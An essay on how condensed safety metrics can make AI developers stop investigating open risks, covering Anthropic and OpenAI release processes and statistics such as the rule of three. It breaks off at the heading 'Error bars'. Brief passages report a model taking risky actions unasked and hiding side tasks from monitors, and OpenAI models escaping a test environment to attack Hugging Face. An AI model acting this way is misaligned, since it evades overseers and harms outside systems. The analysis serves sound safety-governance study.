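# How Summary Safety Metrics Create False Closure in AI Developers' Decisions

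## How test results reach the people who decide on a release

Before AI developers release a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, sometimes with hundreds of tests. The executives who approve a release cannot read every result, so their staff condense the results into summary metrics, which are scores, ratings, colours, verdicts or headline sentences that stand in for a larger body of safety evidence. These summaries can lead people to stop looking into a risk that the underlying evidence leaves open, which is called false closure. How easily this happens depends partly on how results move through a company and who sees what at each stage.

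An evaluation is one or more tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model tasks and grade its answers or actions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tests that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The testers want to know the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that almost never refuses, since a low score caused by refusals would tell them little. Other evaluations test conduct, such as whether the model deceives its users or takes risky steps that nobody asked for.

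A threshold is a preset level of capability or risk at which a developer says it will act differently. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Nobody can test for this capability directly, since that would mean giving novices the model and seeing whether they made a weapon. The automated tests measure proxies for it, and for each test OpenAI sets in advance a score that it treats as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold.

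Developers set thresholds in a safety framework, their published policy on severe risks. It usually names the risks, the safeguards for each threshold and the people who decide. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve developers with frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that calls for a framework.

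A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe the model's tests and their results. The card is the public's main source of information on the release, but the executives who approve it work from other documents.

### One release at Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the steps that led to that decision. Anthropic began testing during training, using several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points. Some were "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some snapshots did better on tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and others did better on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic included the scores of all the snapshots in the final assessment, a cautious choice because a low score from one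 could not hide a high score from another.

Specialist teams then evaluated the model: one for biology, one for cybersecurity and a new one called Takeoff Intel ("takeoff" is the field's word for a rapid rise in AI capability). They summarised their findings in a capability report. A separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report. The report and the criticism went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework, and to the CEO. Meanwhile more evidence came in, and Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results. Takeoff Intel issued a final version of the report, Alignment Stress Testing commented on it, and the officer and the CEO made the decision.

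The officer and the CEO had to decide which AI Safety Level, or package of protections, Opus 4.6 required. The decision depended on whether the model crossed either of two thresholds. A model crosses the first, AI R&D-4, if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The second, CBRN-4, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They determined that Opus 4.6 crossed neither and released it under ASL-3, the third safety level.

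The first of these findings was a close call. On short benchmark tasks, the model had roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set as the limit for easily concluding that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do the whole job. Anthropic disclosed this in the card and added that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to make such findings with confidence.

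All of this is the company's own account, but few developers offer as much. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on whether they provide for a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic received 75%, and the median was 0%.

### OpenAI's route

At OpenAI, every model covered by the framework first goes through the automated tests. Staff compile the results, with any observations that affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from across the company. The group can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert attempts to misuse the model or a laboratory study.

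If the automated tests stay under their preset scores, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. It can ask for more evidence first, but it does not have to, even though OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI's reason is that people keep finding ways to get more out of a model.

A model that has crossed a threshold also requires a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur and the safeguards against each, gives evidence that those safeguards work, and assesses the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, further testing of the safeguards, or stronger ones. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and may decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to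 "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

At both companies, the findings pass through a report and a review before they reach the CEO. Anthropic's stress testers write a critique that is sent up with the report, so if there was disagreement, the CEO should see at least some of it in writing. OpenAI's group turns the reports into a recommendation, and the framework commits the group to sending the leadership that recommendation, the reasons for it and any applicable risks. Whether OpenAI's CEO sees any disagreement depends on how the group writes up its reasons.

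### The forms a summary takes

Along either route the evidence can take several forms, most of which have a public example.

- A test score. Opus 4.6 scored 70.6% on MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about images (Anthropic first printed 70.7% and corrected it). That is a measure of general ability. The result of the staff survey, none out of 16, did the same job in the safety assessment.
- A pass/fail verdict, such as the finding that Opus 4.6 crossed neither threshold. Some verdicts are less final. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development.
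- A risk level, alone or in a scorecard with one row for each kind of risk. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, High for cybersecurity. Astra became the first model it rated Critical, as it announced on September 1 in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.
- A live dashboard, which shows results as they come in. Companies mostly do not publish their internal dashboards. The nearest public thing is a plan from 2023, in which OpenAI (2023) promised a "dynamic" scorecard that its staff would update frequently.
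- A headline sentence. In the introduction to the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic wrote that "the model's overall safety profile is very good".

Scores go into verdicts, and verdicts go into headline sentences. Just before the sentence about the safety profile, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission, and that it had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. Someone who receives only the sentence about the safety profile misses both findings. Because the dashboards and most internal reports are not public, outsiders know much more about how information reaches decision-makers than about what that information is.

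### How OpenAI's scorecard became two reports

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, centred on a scorecard covering cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Each category received two ratings of Low, Medium, High or Critical, one for the model before safety measures ("pre-mitigation") and one for the model after them. OpenAI could deploy a model only if the second rating was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or below. A Preparedness team maintained the scorecard and was to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels "speculative".

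OpenAI replaced this arrangement in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Capabilities Report as the document "formerly known as the 'Preparedness Scorecard'" and adds a Safeguards Report alongside it. OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels because, according to the framework's change log, they played no operational part in the work. It also removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI had previously checked safety measures by rerunning the same capability tests on the protected model. It now called that approach flawed and committed to assessing each safeguard separately.

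The important change for readers is that the two reports separate a model's ability from its safeguards, which one rating used to combine. A "Medium" after mitigation could mean a weak model or a strong one with good safeguards, and readers had to check the other column to tell which. Ability is still summarized as a level.

Both companies have kept revising their frameworks. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its framework on February 24, 2026, weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, and moved away from fixed safety levels toward written arguments, including periodic Risk Reports. The latest known version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones, so the chain from specialist teams to the CEO may well be much the same as it was for Opus 4.6.

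OpenAI's position is less settled. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document for Californian and European law and kept the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation". Then, during a test, unreleased OpenAI models escaped their environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evidence about Astra followed soon after. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework; Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by early December. In the 2025 version, it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra seems to have reached that level before the update.

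There is also a dispute about who now combines the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the division by subject is undisputed, and concluded in the original article that no single team now has a complete view of the evidence. OpenAI responds that the subject leads all report to its head of safety. If so, the head of safety or someone more senior combines the separate findings.

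### Why decision-makers need summaries

Executives would struggle to read all the evidence behind a release, and any who did would still have to decide which findings mattered, probably less well than the specialists would. The last entry in the contents list of the Opus 4.6 card is on page 212. The evaluations that the safety framework required take up almost forty pages, and the assessment of the model's conduct draws on automated audits of thousands of transcripts. The card is a summary of all this evidence.

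Release decisions also have deadlines. OpenAI said it made the 2025 revision partly because it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card has a separate heading for "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Unlike raw results, a summary also commits its writers to a claim that others can challenge. Anthropic's stress testers, for example, need a report to criticise.

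A quick summary need not end the inquiry. After a few days of results on Astra, OpenAI first concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It tightened security immediately because of this conclusion, but left the question open and kept testing. OpenAI announced 25 days later that the model met the threshold.

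## What closure is, and when it is false

Closure is the point at which people stop gathering and weighing evidence on a question and go with the answer they have. They can reopen the question later, but only if something gives them a reason to. After a few days of results on Astra, OpenAI acted on a provisional answer but kept testing, whereas stopping then would have closed the question.

Every decision needs closure, because staff could always run one more test. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows the relevant options and can calculate which is best. Real people can't do this, so Simon proposed that they satisfice, meaning they set an aspiration level, the least they would accept, and stop searching when they find an option that meets it. Someone selling a car might take the first offer above $8,000.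 The seller may miss a better offer but doesn't have to keep waiting for one.

Satisficing, or stopping at an option that is good enough, is often sensible. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveyed more than sixty years of work on it and found that it can work very well under uncertainty, where people don't know the probabilities, though it usually does worse than calculating the best option under risk, where they do. Nobody knows the probability that a new AI model will help someone make a weapon, so a developer is not making a mistake simply by stopping at "good enough".

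OpenAI's preset test scores work somewhat like aspiration levels, because the Safety Advisory Group may stop if a model stays under all of them. But unlike the car seller, who is looking for something good and loses some money by stopping early, the testers are looking for a danger and may miss it if they stop early. Good results on the tests they ran are also weak evidence about what other tests would show.

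### Three conditions

Closure is false when three things are true together:

- The evidence leaves a question open, and the answer could change the decision.
- The summary does not present that question as open.
- People stop inquiring because of the summary.

The first condition has to mention the decision because evidence always leaves some questions open. A developer may not know whether its model writes better sonnets in French or Italian, but neither answer would affect the release. An open question matters if some realistic answer to it would have led the developer to delay, add safeguards, or release the model to fewer people.

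The relevant summary is the one the decision-makers used. A warning on page 150 of a system card doesn't help an executive who approved the release based only on a one-page memo. It may still help the public, so the same documents can produce false closure in one group of readers but not another.

To see whether a summary caused people to stop investigating, imagine two boards with the same model, test results and deadline. One receives a page with the words "below the biology threshold" and approves the release. The other receives the same words and one more sentence, "The model answered nearly every question correctly, so this test can no longer show that it is below the threshold," and asks for a laboratory study. Since only the summaries differ, the missing sentence explains why the first board stopped, and that board's closure was false.

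Now suppose both boards approve the release because a competitor is about to launch and neither would have waited. The first board still received a misleading summary, but it stopped inquiring because of the competitor, not the summary. A better summary would have left the board better informed without changing its decision.

### What false closure is not

Closure can be false even when the conclusion is true, because "false" describes how the inquiry ended. Suppose a developer tests a model's knowledge of biology with twenty easy questions, and the model fails most of them because of a formatting error. Staff report that the model has no dangerous biological ability, the board approves the release without asking further, and the model later turns out to be harmless. The board stopped because a summary made the question look settled when the evidence had left it open, so it was right only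 by luck. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has made a similar distinction in practice, agreeing with a developer's conclusion while finding the evidence for it inadequate.

A conclusion can also be wrong without false closure. Testers can work carefully, report every doubt they have, and still reach a wrong conclusion because of something they didn't expect.

Informed acceptance of a risk is different again. A board might read, in plain words, that nobody knows whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen, discuss it, decide that the benefits are worth the risk, and release the model. The directors may be reckless, and may even be breaking the company's own framework, but they know the question is open, so a clearer summary would not help them. Someone who objects to their decision has to argue about how much risk is acceptable or who should have the power to accept it.

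Concealment depends on what the writer of a summary intends. A manager who deletes a worrying result so that the board won't ask about it is concealing it, and the board may then close the question falsely. But false closure can also happen without dishonesty, as when a manager leaves out the same result because the template has no space for it or because last quarter's report didn't have one like it. An investigator who looks only for dishonesty will miss such cases.

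Overconfidence is a belief held more firmly than it deserves. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) investigated whether people become overconfident because they look for reasons that support their chosen answer and disregard reasons against it. Overconfidence can contribute to false closure, but a researcher who is far too sure that a model is safe may keep testing it because more tests are scheduled. And a board may have the right confidence in every number it receives without learning that nobody tested the model with internet access. The directors aren't overconfident about that question, because they have no belief about it.

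### Nguyen's argument

These definitions don't explain why a summary would make anyone stop. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has the most developed explanation. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, is mainly concerned with manipulation, and one of the two main examples is conspiracy theories. The other is the numerical measures that large institutions use. The argument has four steps:

1. People have limited time and attention, and practical questions rarely have a point where an inquiry is complete. People therefore need some quick signal that they have thought enough.
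2. The feeling of clarity is one such signal. When something confuses people, they keep investigating. When it feels clear, they move on.
3. The feeling of clarity can occur without understanding, and systems of numbers are good at producing it.
4. So people who use such systems may end their inquiries too early.

Nguyen calls the second step a "ruling supposition" and offers no direct proof of it. The case for it is that it would explain why conspiracy theories satisfy people, why official indicators are so hard to dislodge, and why familiar ideas are easy to accept. Nguyen acknowledges that this kind of support can only make the supposition plausible, and that the supposition needs more empirical study. The claim is also modest in scope, since clarity is one signal among several and people can learn to use different ones.

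Nguyen cites related studies on fluency, the ease with which people process information. They found that people are more likely to believe a statement in a more legible font. To answer the objection that nobody would end an important inquiry over a font, Nguyen turns to the experience of understanding a subject, which lets people sort new cases quickly, see connections and explain things to others. A system that makes all this feel easy will make people feel that they understand, even if they don't.

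Numbers feel easy to work with. People can average them, rank them, graph them and send them to another department that will know how to use them, partly because whoever produced the numbers removed the context. Nguyen describes a former employer, a university that scored its courses against a list of official learning outcomes. When Nguyen entered students' test scores, the database automatically updated the results for the department, the college and the university's "Core Values". Anyone could trace a multiple-choice test up to a value like Community. This made people feel they understood how the university taught its students, though GPAs and similar measures are imperfect signs of a good education. Nguyen particularly worries that people stop asking whether the measure was the right one to use.

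All of this can happen without anyone trying to manipulate others. Nguyen accepts that bureaucracies need numbers and usually adopt them for good reasons, but thinks the features that make numbers useful also make them seductive.

The argument applies most to the parts of a release decision that have no preset threshold. Nguyen distinguishes open-ended inquiries from satisficing, in which people set a minimum in advance and don't need to rely on a feeling to know when to stop. OpenAI's group has preset scores for its automated tests, but it has to use judgement to decide whether those were the right tests and whether a surprising result deserves another week. A feeling of clarity could lead the group to settle those questions too early.

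### Do people need a signal to stop?

Psychologists have studied the wish to be done with a question since at least the 1980s. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) calls it the need for cognitive closure, a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. Some people have more of it than others, and circumstances can raise it in anyone. People who feel it try to reach an answer as soon as possible and then keep it as long as possible. Kruglanski's page *The Need for Closure* lists time pressure and fatigue among the conditions that may bring it on, and both are common in the week before a release.

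*What makes you so sure?* (Mayseless and Kruglanski, 1987) reports three experiments on how wanting an answer affects an inquiry. People with a strong need for structure came up with fewer alternative hypotheses in an object-recognition task, and they were more confident from the start across the experiments. Fear of being wrong had the opposite effect. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, had similarly predicted that the 344 students and trainee teachers in their studies would hold on to early impressions more under time pressure and less when they expected someone to evaluate their judgement.

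This work supports the first step of Nguyen's argument, that people want inquiries to end, and it finds that they want this more when thinking takes more effort. It gives less support to the claim about clarity, because Kruglanski's explanation competes with Nguyen's as much as it supports it. Nguyen argues that people stop because they feel they understand, while in Kruglanski's account they may stop because they want an answer and one is available. A tired executive could then approve a release based on a summary they found unclear. The two accounts also suggest different remedies. A company should make the doubts in its summaries more visible if the problem is clarity, but move the deadline or make someone answerable for mistakes if the problem is the wish to finish.

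### What doctors do with an early diagnosis

Medicine offers the closest thing to a direct test, because researchers can give doctors an early answer and watch what they do next. Doctors use the term "premature closure" for failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Unlike false closure, it doesn't require a summary, because a doctor's own first impression can be enough to cause it.

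*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) analysed 100 diagnostic errors, 33 of which involved a death. Cognitive problems contributed to 74% of the errors and problems with the system, such as poor communication, to 65%; many errors involved both. Premature closure was the most common single cause. However, the study included only wrong diagnoses, so it did not measure how often the same doctors stopped considering alternatives just as early and were right.

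Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe medical students settling on a diagnosis too early. They gave 58 students twelve written cases, some of which included a striking but misleading detail, such as an old prostate cancer in a patient whose liver was failing. When the detail came at the start, the students' average accuracy score fell from 0.27 to 0.11, where 1 is a correct diagnosis. They also read faster, spending 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49. When the detail came at the end, accuracy fell to 0.17 but reading time didn't change significantly. We would expect this if an early answer makes people pay less attention to what follows.

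The effect on reading time is small, and the researchers note that students may have been reading to confirm their first idea, which is a different fault from stopping. The instructions also told students to hurry and that "the first impression is often correct". The study measured time, not a feeling of clarity. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* reports a result closer to that feeling. Physicians changed their initial diagnosis 48% of the time, but they did so less often the more certain they had been, so certainty seemed to discourage them from reopening the question.

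### One patient, different verdicts

A real experiment resembles the thought experiment with two boards. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) had 156 medical students play the doctor on call in an emergency department, treating a simulated heart attack. The patient was a mannequin, and an experienced physician answered for it from another room. Only the patient's reply to why he had come varied. He said that his family doctor suspected a heart attack, that his family doctor suspected a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), or just that it was an emergency.

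Without a prior diagnosis, 92% of the students recognised the heart attack, and 94% did when given the correct one. When given the wrong one, 27% did, and 60% repeated the family doctor's mistake, even though they'd had an extra minute to check it. Experience helped but didn't fully protect against the error. Among 44 physicians, 95% were right without a prior diagnosis and 65% with the wrong one. The physicians' part of the trial stopped early because the difference was already large enough. Stopping early for this reason tends to exaggerate an effect, so the true gap may be smaller.

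The wrong diagnosis changed what people looked into but not how many questions they asked. Students given the wrong diagnosis asked seven questions, as many as those given none, although they asked fewer per minute. Physicians also asked about as many questions with the wrong diagnosis as without it. Those who had heard "pulmonary embolism" were more likely to order a blood test for clots and examine the patient's legs. Among the students given the wrong diagnosis, those who asked what the pain was like and where it spread were more likely to get the right answer. Students who knew that these are typical signs of a heart attack were no more likely to ask about them.

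So people can close one question while still working on others. After a reassuring verdict on biology, a developer can run hundreds of other tests and never return to biology. The number of tests therefore doesn't show whether a particular question was closed.

The students who received the correct diagnosis asked only five questions, and nearly all of these students were right. Relying on someone else's conclusion saved them effort and did no harm. A family doctor's opinion is also evidence, and ignoring it would be odd. The trial can't fully separate reasonable trust from stopping too soon, but a few basic questions would have exposed the error, and many students never asked them.

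The trial also bears on Nguyen's third step, about numbers. The family doctor's verdict was two or three words long and contained no number. This suggests that a ready-made answer from a trusted source can redirect an inquiry without any of the pleasures of quantification. For AI developers, replacing scores with sentences might therefore not help much if the sentences are just as final. Numbers may strengthen the effect, but this is the least tested part of the argument. None of these medical studies tests it, and Nguyen's case for it rests mostly on history and sociology.

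The medical evidence also has limits. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* reports that physicians made the wrong diagnosis in 52 of 111 attempts at five cases, but premature closure was the main cause in only one of the five. Other mistakes, such as misidentifying a finding, were more common overall. In *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017) gave 75 students, residents and senior doctors cases in which later information contradicted earlier information. The senior doctors were no more accurate than the students. People did better if they kept more possible diagnoses in mind, asked for more information and were willing to switch, though the study doesn't show that these habits were the cause. Participants in both studies also worked on individual patients, whereas an AI company has weeks, several teams and sometimes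 a formal critic. These could protect it from premature closure, but having more people also means that each can assume somebody else checked.

### The objection from hindsight

A sceptic could say that false closure is just a name for bad luck. After any accident, investigators can find a reassuring report that someone had read and a question that went unpursued, but there were hundreds of such questions before the accident, and most would have revealed no problem.

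Good evidence supports this worry. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of how a colleague had reached a diagnosis and to list the cognitive biases they saw. The ending implied that the diagnosis was correct in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also couldn't agree on which biases were present. Anyone who "recognises" false closure in an account of a disaster should expect knowledge of the outcome to mislead them in the same way, as should readers of the analysis by Graber and colleagues, whose cases were all known errors.

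The objection is strong against diagnosing false closure from accidents alone, but it doesn't affect the definition, because none of the three conditions depends on the outcome. The developer with the twenty easy questions closed its inquiry falsely even though nothing went wrong. Proof of false closure has to come from records that people made before they knew the outcome.

Suppose a company's framework requires stronger safeguards for models above a biology threshold, so whether a model is above it could change the release. On Monday a tester writes that a model has answered every question on a biology test correctly, so the test can't show that the model is below the threshold. On Wednesday the board receives a page that says "Biology: below threshold". On Thursday a director asks whether biology needs more work. According to the minutes, someone points to the page and the board moves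 on. That afternoon, the head of testing cancels a planned laboratory study and gives the board's page as the reason. This would be false closure whether the release went well or badly.

The tester's note shows that the question was open at the time, and the framework shows that it mattered. The exact version of the board's page that the directors received shows what they could have known. The minutes and the cancellation show why the work stopped. Without them, the company could reasonably reply that the directors had heard about the problem in conversation and accepted it. A vague worry is weaker evidence than the tester's note, but it is still evidence if it is dated. For example, before OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in 2025, which it soon withdrew, some of its testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

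To find out how often this happens, a company could examine all its releases from a year, including the uneventful ones. It could give the evidence and the summaries to reviewers who don't know the outcomes, and ask them which open questions the summaries left out. To learn whether the summaries made people stop, it could run the experiment with the two boards. One group of reviewers would get the usual page and another would get a page that lists the open questions, and the company would compare how many in each group ask for more tests.

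Outsiders can rarely prove that a summary caused false closure. They can sometimes show from a system card that a question was open and that a headline sentence left it out. To show that executives stopped looking into the question because of that sentence, they would need internal reports, minutes or messages, which companies seldom publish. People who publicly allege false closure can therefore usually show that a summary was misleading, but not whether it affected a decision.

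## Turning many findings into one number

A model that swears at a user and a model that helps someone make a nerve agent have both failed a safety test, but the failures have little else in common. To put both into one score, a developer has to convert them into amounts on a common scale, which sociologists call commensuration. Much of the research on it builds on a 1998 article by Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens. Mennicken and Espeland (2019) review that research in *What's New with Numbers?* and point out that people have to agree on categories before they can measure anything. An AI developer has to decide what counts as a failure and which failures belong together before its staff can count them and combine the counts into a rating or an index. These combined figures are often used by people who had no part in making them, and they look precise even when they aren't.

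The magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks American law schools with one formula, although some train public servants and others have quite different aims. *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) discusses interviews with deans, who could list what was special about their schools and were frustrated that outsiders looked only at the rank. When asked what a dean should do, Sauder suggested teaching people that a change of one rank means nothing, while a change of ten might mean something.

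### Why institutions under suspicion prefer numbers

The historian Theodore Porter's book *Trust in Numbers* (1995) gives an influential explanation of why institutions keep reducing many findings to one number, even though so much gets lost. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) sets out the argument more briefly. Heavy reliance on numbers can be a sign of weakness. Unlike experts whom everybody trusts, who can rely on their judgement, experts whom outsiders suspect of bias adopt strict numerical rules because following a rule looks less like favouring a friend.

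Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. Members of Congress wanted projects for their districts and rarely asked hard questions about the Corps' estimates. A 1936 law then required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. Electricity companies and railways didn't want competition from public dams and canals, so they sent people to hearings to attack the Corps' figures, and the Corps had to explain its interest rates and freight forecasts. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency calculated benefits differently, got contradictory results, and fought for more than a decade over who should build the dam. Uniform methods came out of fights like this one, and Porter doubts that engineers naturally want to quantify everything.

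American accountants were less willing to give up their judgement. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on a professional's opinion. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts without standard categories, and the accountants largely lost the argument. Porter notes that legal accounts can still be thoroughly misleading.

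Summary metrics do have benefits. If two developers run the same test the same way, outsiders can compare their models, which they can't do with two written assessments. A published failure rate also gives critics a specific claim to check. And a rule that staff set before the results come in protects against favouritism, because an executive who badly wants a release can play down a "moderate concern" more easily than a failure rate of 5% where the limit was 1%.

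The Corps' history also complicates Nguyen's argument that numbers make people stop inquiring too early. In those hearings the numbers prolonged the inquiry, because the Corps' opponents had the expertise and the motive to ask how it had arrived at them. Few people outside an AI company can ask such questions about its safety scores and expect an answer. Suspicion also doesn't always push institutions toward numbers. Anthropic, for example, is under plenty of outside scrutiny and has moved toward written arguments.

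### What an average hides

Suppose a developer tests a model on ten categories of risk, with 1,000 prompts in each. The model fails once in each of nine categories, such as profanity and bad financial advice, a rate of 0.1%. In the tenth, help with biological weapons, it fails on 50 prompts, or 5%. That makes 59 failures in 10,000 prompts, and the developer reports that the model passed 99.41% of its safety tests.

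The figure is correct, but it doesn't show that 50 of the 59 failures concern biological weapons. It would be the same if the 5% failure rate were for profanity, or if the model failed 0.59% of the time in every category. The developer could also raise the pass rate to 99.66%, without changing the model, by adding ten more easy categories with one failure in 1,000 each.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly refused 0.68% of harmless questions on sensitive topics. In a harder version of the test, where users added elaborate justifications to their questions, the rate fell to 0.04%. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the harder test was only in English and left out a category on high-yield explosives, where the model was more cautious. So the mix of questions probably affected the score more than their difficulty did.

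An obvious fix is to weight failures by severity. The table compares the model above (Model A) with a hypothetical Model B that fails 1% of the time in each of the ten categories. It shows their weighted failure rates for different weights on biological weapons, with each of the nine milder categories given a weight of 1.

| Weight on biological weapons | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59% | 1.00% |
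| 2 | 0.99% | 1.00% |
| 3 | 1.33% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 2.68% | 1.00% |
| 100 | 4.60% | 1.00% |

Model A looks safer if the weight is 2 and more dangerous if it is 3. The test results can't settle which weight is right, because that depends on how many profane answers are as bad as one useful answer about a pathogen. Most people would probably choose a weight far above 3, and some would refuse to set one at all. An unweighted average has the same problem, because it weights each category by its number of prompts, which the developer chooses. If staff choose the weights after seeing the results, they can choose which model looks safer. Porter's institutions adopted rules to avoid this sort of discretion.

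### What a clean record allows

Suppose the developer then breaks the results down by category and finds no failures in 300 tests on biological weapons. The true failure rate could still be above zero, though the developer might read the result as zero.

Let p be the true failure rate. If the tests are independent, the model passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, set this probability to 5%:

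(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model passes every test, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of tests. With 300 tests, the limit is 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty, so the developer can exclude only higher rates. If people then use the model a million times in the same way, a 1% rate means about 10,000 failures. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

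The same rule applies to small surveys. In one, none of 16 Anthropic employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Even if the 16 were a random sample of a large staff, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed (the exact formula gives slightly less than the rule's 3/16).

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to public safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score leaves room for a failure rate of 0.57%. A model that fails 1% of the time would get a perfect score only 0.5% of the time. One that fails once in 1,000 requests would get it 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would get it 95% of the time. Such tests are therefore good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones, and Kaur rejects the view that they are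 close to worthless.

Rare failures still matter because people use these models so much. The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that models with similar scores can differ by a factor of ten or more in expected failures. Pass rates of 99.9% and 99.99% look almost the same, but over a million uses they correspond to about 1,000 and 100 failures.

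### When the tests aren't independent or realistic

The rule of three assumes independent tests. If a tester asks 300 versions of one question and the model treats them all alike, the tester has in effect run one test. Most cases are less extreme, but developers often write prompts from templates, and a model that refuses one prompt from a template will tend to refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 tests then count as about 88 independent tests, and the limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but related prompts clearly make a clean record weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

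A test that doesn't resemble real use causes a worse problem, because a larger sample won't fix it. The failures could all come from a kind of request that testers almost never try but users make every day. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real questions. The real questions came from ordinary users, so this doesn't show that the test prompts are bad imitations of attacks. But a developer needs some further argument to forecast a failure rate for the public from one on AdvBench.

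Kaur also argues that adding more fixed prompts is an inefficient way to look for rare dangers. If a campaign by skilled attackers would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful response, for a harm that an unsafe model produces once per 1,000 prompts. This comparison requires knowing both percentages. A developer could estimate the first by running the same attack on a model known to be dangerous, but Kaur finds that almost no laboratory publishes the result of such a check.

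### Error bars

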